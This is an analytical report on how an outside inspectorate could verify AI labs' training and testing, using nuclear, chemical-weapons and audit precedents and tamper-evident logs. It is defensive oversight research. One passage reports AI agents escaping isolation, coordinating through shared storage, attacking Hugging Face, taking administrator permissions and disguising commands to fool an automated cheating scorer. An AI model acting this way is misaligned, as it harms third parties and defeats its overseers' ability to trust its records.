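On 8 June 2022, the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at three undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency that it would remove the monitoring equipment that its safeguards agreement did not require. AFP's *Iran's removal of monitoring cameras may scupper nuclear talks* (2022) reported that, by Grossi's count, 27 cameras were being removed and about 40 would remain. The next day, inspectors themselves took down cameras at three of the monitored locations and stored them there, with their data, under IAEA seals.

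Iran's atomic energy organisation said that the agency had mistaken its goodwill for a duty, according to Iran International. It also said that the cameras required under the NPT would keep running. Iran therefore removed only the equipment it had a legal argument for removing, which suggests that monitoring is better protected when the host has a binding duty to accept it than when the host agrees to it voluntarily.

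The IAEA had already said that the data lost at Karaj would prevent it from recovering full continuity of knowledge about certain centrifuge parts made since February 2021. It now added that it could no longer be fully confident that Iran would have declared all the centrifuges it had produced. If the cameras returned within three to four weeks, the agency might still be able to check whether Iran's declarations matched the recordings. After a longer gap, it would need much stricter measures.

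The parties did not revive the deal in that time. In May 2025, the IAEA acknowledged that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025).

A later visit can't easily fill a gap like this. An inspector who counts 1,000 centrifuges today can't tell whether the workshop made 1,000 or 1,200. An inspector at an AI lab would have the same difficulty with checkpoints, because the lab could have produced an extra one during the gap and copied it elsewhere.

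### After the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States later joined the attacks, and the agency then withdrew its inspectors. After the attacks, Iran passed a law that lets its Supreme National Security Council withhold cooperation until certain security conditions are met (Rauf, 2025, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*).

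Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Under the IAEA's guidelines, inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to do so for 17 months. Rauf, a former IAEA official, calculates that the uranium would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long. The agency still studies satellite images of the sites, but these can't show what is inside a truck at a tunnel entrance.

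Several attempts to restore access have failed or stalled:

- In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but set no timetable. Later that month, UN sanctions on Iran returned through a process that France, Germany and the United Kingdom had started before the agreement, and Iran suspended most of its cooperation.
- The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026).
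- In June 2026, the two sides in the war signed a memorandum on ending it. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead, but the bombed sites stayed closed.
- On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the move and can veto any resolution.

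Iran has continued to admit inspectors to its Bushehr power plant, most recently on 12–15 September 2026. The plant runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%, so it is much less sensitive than the bombed sites. Rauf says Russia insisted on the 2025 inspections there to meet the terms of its nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran. A country that supplies an AI lab's chips might likewise be able to insist on inspections. The lab's government might also grant access only to the data centres that matter least.

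### What Iran and the IAEA say

In a report sent to its member states on 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The agency also said it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

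Iran's main argument is that normal inspections are impossible while it is under threat. It told the IAEA that talks on resuming them could not proceed because the US president kept threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also asked for assurances of confidentiality, but said it was still committed to its safeguards obligations and would resume meeting them in full when conditions allowed. Iran has argued elsewhere that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime and that it can't provide safe access to bombed buildings.

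Russia and China support much of this. In a joint statement with Iran, which Al-Manar reported in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, they said that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran had credible assurances that they would not recur.

The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but maintains the safeguards agreement remains in force. It says its inspectors can return at short notice, and has suggested that Iran readmit them in gradual, technical steps. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

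Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of the attacked sites while it refused to condemn the attacks. He called the suspension a wartime security measure that had nothing to do with secrecy, according to the Savage Minds newsletter article *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. Iranian diplomats also complain that the IAEA condemned Russian attacks on Ukrainian nuclear plants more strongly, but the agency says it condemned both equally.

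Iran's fear of attack is reasonable, since its nuclear sites have been bombed in two campaigns. Unexploded bombs and chemical contamination could also delay visits to the damaged buildings. But Iran also hasn't sent updated reports on its nuclear material, which it could do without letting anyone in. It may be hiding the uranium from bombers, keeping open the option of building a weapon, or both, and the IAEA can't tell which from Vienna.

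### Sealed cameras in Syria

Inspectors in Syria had more success with virtual witnessing. In September 2013, during its civil war, Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons. It declared 23 sites to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors visited 21 but considered the other two too dangerous to reach.

For one of these sites, near Aleppo, the inspectors used a tamper-proof camera that they had fitted with GPS, according to Millennium Post's *Inspectors verify all but one of Syria’s chemical facilities*. Syrian personnel took sealed cameras to the site and filmed it, following the inspectors' guidance. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2013) reported that the exact location and time of filming were then "fully authenticated".

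A GPS receiver calculates its position and the time from satellite signals. If the receiver and camera are sealed together, the host can't easily film a different ruin or pass off old footage as new. A capable state could still transmit false GPS signals, but an inspectorate can reduce that risk by comparing the footage with satellite images of the building.

The pictures showed a long-abandoned building with extensive battle damage, which matched Syria's declaration. Inspectors had also checked the items from both unreachable sites against the declaration, after Syria moved them to accessible places. The OPCW counted the Aleppo site as verified and planned to visit the other site when conditions allowed.

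Trapp (2015), in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*, a review commissioned by the OPCW, says that this was the organisation's first use of such cameras for remote verification and calls the method acceptable. That seems fair for this site, because the footage only had to support the claim that a building was out of use, and the inspectors already knew where its equipment was. Fighting kept them away, whereas in Iran the government itself refused entry.

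An AI inspectorate could use a sealed camera to check that a data centre was empty or that someone had disconnected its chips. The method would work much less well for a safety test, because the camera would show a screen but not which model was producing the answers.

The cameras also couldn't show whether Syria had declared everything. In April 2014, a separate OPCW team began investigating gaps in the declaration by visiting sites, taking samples and interviewing senior figures from the weapons programme. It made its twelfth visit in November 2015.

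### American inspectors in Hong Kong

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has faced a similar problem with China. It inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, reading their working papers and questioning their staff to see whether the audits were sound. For years, Chinese authorities prevented it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing secrecy and national security.

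In 2020, Congress passed a law that threatened to bar Chinese companies from US exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row. In August 2022, China signed an agreement that, according to the PCAOB, gave it the access it had demanded:

- The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Otherwise they could have steered it towards the cleanest files.
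- Its inspectors would see complete working papers, with nothing blacked out, and could keep the information they needed.
- They could interview anyone involved in the audits directly.

The PCAOB then tested whether China would honour the agreement. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had reviewed, so the inspections were more than a formality.

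An AI inspectorate would want the same three things: to choose which test reports to open, to see them in full, and to question the engineers who ran the tests. The PCAOB also had leverage, because Chinese companies might have lost access to American investors if it had refused to declare itself satisfied. The IAEA had less leverage over Iran, which was already under heavy sanctions. A country with a leading AI lab might care more about access to foreign chips or customers than about a critical report.

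### How to interpret an outage

Disputes over monitoring often begin when a feed stops transmitting. Suppose an AI inspectorate receives 1,000 data streams from a host's data centres, and each works 99.9% of the time, roughly the availability the IAEA reports for its own equipment. On average, one stream is down at a time (1,000 × 0.001 = 1). If failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one stream is down at any moment.

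Each stream would be down for almost nine hours a year. If a typical outage lasted four hours, the inspectorate would see about six new ones a day. It couldn't treat every outage as evidence of cheating, and a host that wanted to hide something for an afternoon could disguise the interruption as an ordinary fault.

A single outage is weak evidence that the host is hiding something. For a rough calculation, suppose the inspectorate thinks there is a 1% chance that the host will hide something this month, and that it would have to disable one particular camera to do so. There is also about a 17% chance that an innocent fault will interrupt that camera during the month. If the camera goes down, the probability that the host is hiding something rises only from 1% to about 6%.

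Suppose the inspectorate then asks to visit and the host refuses. If a cheating host would refuse 80% of the time and an honest one only 5%, the probability of cheating rises to about 49%. The refusal is much stronger evidence than the outage. But if the country is under attack, even an honest host might refuse half the time, and the probability would be only about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Iran's refusal is hard to interpret.

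Simultaneous outages are more suspicious than single ones. If two cameras watch the same door and fail independently, both will be down for only about half a minute a year. A longer joint failure probably has a common cause, such as a power cut, a network fault or tampering. The inspectorate can compare the outage with records from the power company or nearby equipment. Putting the two cameras on separate power supplies and networks also helps.

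Visiting after every outage would be impractical, so the two sides could agree on a procedure in advance:

1. When a stream stops, the host reports the fault and the inspectorate checks nearby devices.
2. When the connection returns, the device sends the data it stored during the outage. If the data are complete and correctly signed, the inspectorate closes the case.
3. If the device stays silent past a deadline, or its stored data are missing, inspectors visit promptly to examine the seals, recover the storage device and question staff.
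4. If the host refuses the visit, the inspectorate reports that it can no longer confirm compliance, and the consequences agreed in advance apply.

The deadline should depend on what the host could do during the gap. The IAEA's limit of three to four weeks in 2022 applied to checking Iran's declarations about its nuclear programme, and would be far too long for some AI work. If a training run lasts three months, a two-day gap hides about 2% of it. The same gap could hide an entire safety test, and copying a model's weights could take much less time. For the most important streams, the inspectorate would probably need staff close enough to get there in time and the right to visit within a day, which the IAEA has for some visits.

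The inspectorate should also track the total number of outages over time. If availability fell to 99%, an average of ten streams would be down at any time, and a host could hide much more among them. A host might let reliability slip gradually so that the inspectorate got used to the outages. The agreement could set a yearly limit on downtime and require permanent on-site staff if the host exceeded it.

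In its November report, the IAEA said it couldn't rule out diversion, but it didn't accuse Iran of diverting anything. An AI inspectorate should be able to make the same kind of finding and have it trigger a response, because it may never be able to prove what happened during a gap in monitoring. The IAEA's Board took about 15 months after the first strikes to refer Iran to the Security Council, and an AI lab could train and release several models in that time.

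## What could read-only access to a lab's systems show about training and testing?

Sealed cameras can help show that an AI lab's chips stayed in a building, but most evidence of what the lab did with them is in its own software. Engineers keep detailed records so they can tell which jobs crashed and which settings produced better models. An inspectorate abroad could view these records through a read-only account without sending anyone to the lab.

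### What the account could open

Labs organise their records differently, but a large developer is likely to have something like the following.

| Record | What it contains | Claim it could support | What the inspectorate must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler records | Each job that ran on the chips, who started it, how many chips it used and for how long | A training run or test took place on certain dates | Every job on those chips went through this scheduler |
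| Run configurations | The settings for a job, such as its starting checkpoint, data and program version | The lab trained or tested the model in the agreed way | The job really used these settings |
| Data inventories | The lab's datasets, with their sources, sizes and hashes | The lab used the agreed safety-training data | The files match their labels, and the job read no others |
| Code history | Every saved change to a program, with its author and date | The training or testing program was the agreed version | The lab ran the saved version and not an altered copy |
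| Checkpoints and their hashes | Saved copies of the weights, each with a fingerprint | Two systems used the same weights | Someone computed each hash from the real file |
| Test results | The questions, the model's answers and the scores | The model achieved the reported score | The answers came from the listed checkpoint, and the file covers every attempt |
| Release approvals | Who approved a release, when, and on what evidence | Managers considered the tests before the release | They saw these results, and the date is correct |

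None of these records proves much alone, so the auditor would mainly check them against each other. Suppose the agreed safety training has four rounds. The scheduler should list four jobs, and each job after the first should start from the checkpoint that the previous one produced. If the third round starts from a checkpoint that no listed job produced, at least one job is missing. The auditor should also look for later jobs, because further training can weaken the effects of the safety training.

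A host that wanted to invent a round of training would have to forge matching entries in several systems. Different teams often run those systems, so the host might need several accomplices. Baker and colleagues point out that the success of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and a forgery involving five teams is more likely to leak than one involving a single engineer. But an administrator with broad permissions might be able to change all the records with one script. AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks, also now write some of the records that staff used to write.

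### Following the trail from a released model to its tests

Suppose an agreement requires a lab to run three named safety tests on a model before releasing it. The lab releases the model on 1 June and reports that it ran the tests in mid-May. An auditor abroad starts with the released model and works backwards. In the list below, (H) marks each link that depends on the host's own software.

1. From the product to the deployed weights (H). The lab's deployment system lists the file that its public servers loaded on 1 June, with the file's hash. The auditor did not compute this hash, and can't see from abroad which file is answering customers.
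2. From the deployed weights to the tested checkpoint (H). The lab compressed the model before release, so the hashes differ. The scheduler lists a conversion job on 22 May that took in the tested checkpoint and produced the deployed file.
3. From the tested checkpoint to the test runs (H). The configurations of three test jobs list the right checkpoint and the agreed versions of the questions. The auditor also searches for every other job that used the checkpoint, in case the lab left some attempts out of its report.
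4. From the test runs to the scores (H, in part). The auditor scores the model's answers again with the inspectorate's own software. The scores then no longer depend on the lab's scoring program, but the auditor still relies on the lab's records to know which model gave the answers.
5. From the scores to the approval (H). A release form dated 25 May lists the checkpoint and the three scores, with the name of the manager who approved it. The date comes from the lab's own system.

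This trail would probably catch a careless lab. If a team tested one checkpoint and released a later one by mistake, the conversion job would list the untested checkpoint as its input. The trail is much weaker against a deceptive lab because every link depends at least partly on software that the lab controls.

The inspectorate could reduce this dependence with fairly little effort by requiring the lab to provide the checkpoint's hash before testing began, so that the lab couldn't later substitute another checkpoint.

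The auditor can also check whether the numbers are physically plausible. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model answers each one ten times, with about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, or about 20 million tokens in total. If the chips assigned to the job can generate 2,000 tokens a second, the test should take nearly three hours. If the scheduler shows that the job took six minutes, the job can't have produced those answers.

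Finally, the inspectorate could ask the public product some of the test questions in June. If the model refused 98% of dangerous requests in the May records but the public product refuses only 60% in June, the lab has probably released a different model or changed its filters. Similar scores would be weaker evidence that nothing changed, since two different models might both do well.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using a protected mode available on some AI chips, called a trusted execution environment. It can run only code that both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. Running a model this way during both testing and deployment could establish that the code and weights were the same. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

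### The host controls what the account displays

The host's administrators decide which projects a read-only account can see. They could also hide or edit records, or connect the account to a cleaned-up copy of the system, and the auditor would see an ordinary page with nothing obviously missing. Even so, an account leaves the host less control than the shared screens that FDA often relies on.

Even a cooperative host can provide an incomplete selection of records. In July 2026, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well AI agents could hack. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, began exchanging messages through a storage system that they all used to install software. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's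 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, could see.

METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure but could request datasets. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

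METR checked how complete the larger set was, using a method that an AI inspectorate could copy. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of that activity because parts of many were missing.

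The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. An auditor could similarly pick checkpoints at random from a lab's storage and look for the jobs that produced them. This would reveal large gaps more reliably than small ones. If 1% of the jobs were missing, an auditor who sampled 100 checkpoints would have about a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong. A host that controlled both records could also delete the same job from each.

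Some of the evidence no longer existed by the time METR arrived. On 6 July, while fixing a security problem, OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the storage system, which it said erased an earlier message board. METR saw only one transcript from before that date and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR wasn't missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. Even a repair made in good faith can destroy evidence that someone might want to hide. An AI agreement would need to set minimum periods for keeping records and require the lab to copy them before major repairs.

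Records can also be false without the host's knowledge. METR estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained disguised commands, where the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. The agents' written reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. All the disguised commands METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But someone reading one of those transcripts through a read-only account would have seen a false entry that nobody at OpenAI had written.

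METR also couldn't rule out changes to the message board. Agents had obtained administrator permissions on the computers that hosted it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied it on the 20th. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages significantly.

Reading the records was also hard. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR used AI agents to analyse them, with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that METR did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. METR still thought it could not have done the investigation at all in the time available without AI. An inspectorate should probably use an analysis model that the host did not build, but the host may not let that model read its records.

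### Projects that the account leaves out

Even a perfect record of one project is no evidence about another. A lab could hide a second model without a secret building by training it on the same chips under another name and through a separate scheduler.

Labs already have important models that the public never sees. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that, according to OpenAI, was not intended for products. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, also told METR about three unreleased models that it finished training between July and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and understood that they had different codenames inside the company. An auditor who traced the records back from Anthropic's public products might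 never have found these models.

An inspectorate could look for an omitted project by comparing the scheduler's records with the number of chips the lab owns. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the records account for 7.1 million chip-hours of work, repairs and idle time, 100,000 are missing. That equals ten hours of the whole data centre's capacity, which is far too little to train a large new model but could be enough to run a safety test and hide the result.

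The calculation depends on a reliable count of the chips, and it leaves out any chips in a data centre that the inspectorate doesn't know about. A host could also disguise forbidden work as an ordinary job.

Employees might mention a project that the account leaves out, if they feel safe doing so. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make interviews less useful for finding omitted projects, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

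### What outsiders received in 2025 and 2026

Government institutes mostly test models and don't follow a lab's records. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have tested some unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. They can do this remotely, usually by sending questions to a model that the lab hosts and studying the answers, so they don't have to trust the lab's own scores. But they would still need the records to check whether the lab later releases the same model.

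METR's earlier reviews relied more on documents. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. All of this could be done from abroad, although Anthropic supplied the documents and answers. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report.

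In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to go further by accepting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic has given them company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that employees can share information with the team as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, confidential legal advice and details of the models' architecture.

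This is much closer to the read-only account described above than a package of selected documents would be. METR could still trace a released model to its tests without knowing the architecture, because hashes and job records don't have to reveal it. But withholding the architecture would make it harder to repeat part of a training run independently.

Other embedded arrangements are less settled. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said in September that it was still working out what evaluators could access. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work. This might protect trade secrets, but the lab would also learn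 which records interested the evaluators.

In November, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let METR interview employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with good access can therefore publicly disagree with the lab on an important point.

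But other people can't easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster. His concern is reasonable, but a rival government that saw only METR's conclusions would have to trust METR, which Anthropic had invited in.

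### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, without the developer's invitation. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it require a developer to provide documents and information. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a powerful model's risks across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. They can ask for access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, or through other technical means, including source code.

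A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use both powers remotely, and neither article mentions inspecting a lab's premises.

This is probably the closest existing precedent for overseeing AI labs from abroad, because most leading developers are outside the EU. They cooperate partly because they want to sell there, much as foreign drug factories cooperate with the FDA. But a developer's documentation is its own account of how it trained and tested a model. To check that account, the Commission would have to ask for the underlying job records and results. The rules also mainly concern models that developers put on the EU market, so a model used only for a lab's own research could largely escape them.

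| Arrangement | Remote or on site | What outsiders can reach | Main limit for checking a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes' tests | Usually remote | Answers from a model that the lab hosts | The lab could release a different version |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | On site, six days | Datasets on request, and interviews | No direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
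| METR's team at Anthropic | On site, with company hardware | Internal tools similar to those of risk staff | Anthropic offered the access voluntarily |
| European Commission | Remote | Documents, the model and source code | No stated right to inspect premises |

### How much access should an auditor have?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access by what an auditor can reach. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor study the model's weights and internal calculations, and train it further to see what it could do. Grey-box access falls between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as code, data, documentation and internal test results.

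A read-only account would mainly provide outside-the-box access. An inspector who could read every record but not question the model might accept convincing invented answers. White-box access to a checkpoint would allow a thorough examination of it, but wouldn't show whether the lab had released it. To verify the claim about testing, an inspectorate would therefore need some of both kinds of access, though probably not full access to the weights, which would also be the hardest for a lab to agree to.

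Anthropic's system has three levels, and organisations with more access have more freedom to publish, according to Infobae. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can't veto reports by METR, the only organisation at the highest level, but can require it to redact information in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

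METR wants more than read-only access to investigate serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR asks for complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data with AI tools. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how that data affected the model's behaviour. Those experiments require new training runs, so an outsider could design them from abroad but would need the lab's chips, or equivalent ones, to run them.

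Evaluators also want protection from the companies they examine. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators also argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the lab. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments but does accept free use of the companies' models.

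METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face report that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this concern had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. An inspectorate with a legal right to access a lab's systems would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

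## What can a tamper-evident log prove about a training run?

A tamper-evident log lets an inspectorate abroad detect whether someone at the lab has changed a test score, without keeping a copy of the records. A read-only account can't show this. The lab sends a short fingerprint of the whole log abroad at fixed times, and every later version of the log has to match it.

### From a chain of hashes to a tree

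The simplest design is a chain, in which each new entry contains the hash of the one before. Suppose a lab logs 1,000 entries and gives the inspectorate the hash of the last one. If the lab later alters entry 400, that entry's hash changes. Entry 401 contains that hash, so it changes too, and so does every later entry. The last hash then no longer matches the inspectorate's copy abroad.

Proving that an old entry belongs to a hash chain is slow because it means working through every later entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach estimate that for a log of 80 million events, the proof for one randomly chosen event would take about 800 MB. Their prototype, which used a tree of hashes, needed 3 KB.

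Software builds the tree, known as a Merkle tree, in three steps:

1. It hashes every entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root.

The root depends on every entry in the log. Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D. To prove that the log contains C, the lab sends C itself, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The inspectorate hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, and then combines that with the hash of A and B. If the result matches the root it already holds, C was in the log. The lab can therefore prove that C was logged without revealing A, B or D.

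Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to this *inclusion proof*. A log with one million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is about 640 bytes.

### Sending the root abroad

The lab signs the root, together with the time and the number of entries, and sends it to the inspectorate on a fixed schedule. Until then, the lab can freely rewrite any entries added since the last root was sent. If it sends the root at noon each day and a safety test takes three hours, it could run the test in the evening, dislike the result, then rerun the test and replace the result before noon the next day. Sending a root every few minutes would take almost no extra work and leave much less time for such changes.

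The inspectorate also needs to know that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added. The lab shows this with a *consistency proof*. Suppose the log has four entries on Monday and seven on Tuesday. The lab sends one extra hash covering the three new entries. The inspectorate combines it with Monday's root and should get Tuesday's root. If the lab had altered or deleted any of Monday's entries, it could not find a hash that gives this result. Even for a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

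Crosby and Wallach designed their log for a situation much like this one, with an untrusted log keeper and at least one honest auditor. They stress that the auditor has to keep asking for proofs, because tampering goes undetected if nobody checks the log. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core and a lab would log a checkpoint perhaps once an hour.

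### How the web does it

Web security provides a working precedent for tamper-evident logs. A browser trusts a bank's website because a company called a certification authority has issued a certificate for the site's address. If an authority issues that certificate to the wrong person, that person may be able to impersonate the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a system of public logs for these certificates. The logs let the bank find out about a bad certificate, but they can't stop an authority from issuing one.

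A certificate authority submits each certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, which a browser can demand before it accepts the certificate. A bank can watch the log for certificates for its domain that it never requested. Anyone who holds a timestamp can later ask the log's operator for an inclusion proof. If the operator can't provide one, that is evidence of a fault or fraud.

Two conditions that make certificate logs effective don't hold for AI training. First, Laurie and colleagues intend browsers eventually to refuse any unlogged certificate, which would make it nearly useless, but an AI model works whether or not its training was logged. Governments could tell cloud companies not to host unlogged models for the public, but a lab could still use one internally. Second, a bank knows which certificates it requested for its website, whereas no outsider has a list of the training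 runs a lab has actually carried out.

A dishonest operator can also show different versions of a log to different people. A lab might send one root to the foreign inspectorate and another to its own regulator, and each series of roots would pass every consistency check. Laurie and colleagues say that their specification does not cover a remedy, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

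Crosby and Wallach suggest that recipients compare what they received, or that the log keeper publish each root where everyone can see it. If two recipients hold different roots for the same moment, both signed by the lab, the lab can hardly deny that it kept two logs. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), an IETF draft for a new kind of web certificate, has other parties check that a log is operating correctly and add their own signatures. These parties may also keep copies of the log. Several governments could countersign an AI lab's roots in the same way, and they would learn almost nothing about its models because each root is just a string of 64 characters.

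### Logging a training run

The idea of applying this to AI agreements goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that developers keep a *training transcript* containing a run's settings, its data in the order of use, and its saved checkpoints. Developers would at first hand over only hashes of the transcript. Inspectors could later ask them to show that the transcript was genuine.

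Shavit adapted this from research on "proof of learning", which lets developers prove that they trained a model rather than stole it. Researchers have since found ways to forge the records used by some early schemes. Shavit's problem is harder because a lab hiding a violation has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the training.

For the claim about testing, the log might contain these entries:

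1. Before training, the lab logs hashes of the datasets, the training program and the settings.
2. During training, it logs a hash of each checkpoint and a list of the data used since the previous one. The checkpoint has to include the training program's running averages as well as the weights, or nobody could resume from it exactly.
3. When training ends, it logs the final checkpoint and any compressed version that it makes for release.
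4. Before each safety test, it logs the questions and the testing program. Afterwards, it logs the model's answers and the scores.

The order of the entries matters because a lab could otherwise train a model on forbidden data and then invent an innocent history for it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make this harder by using hashes of the data to calculate the *seed*, the number from which software generates everything random in the run. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. Changing one character in the dataset would produce a completely different order, and the existing checkpoints would no longer match it.

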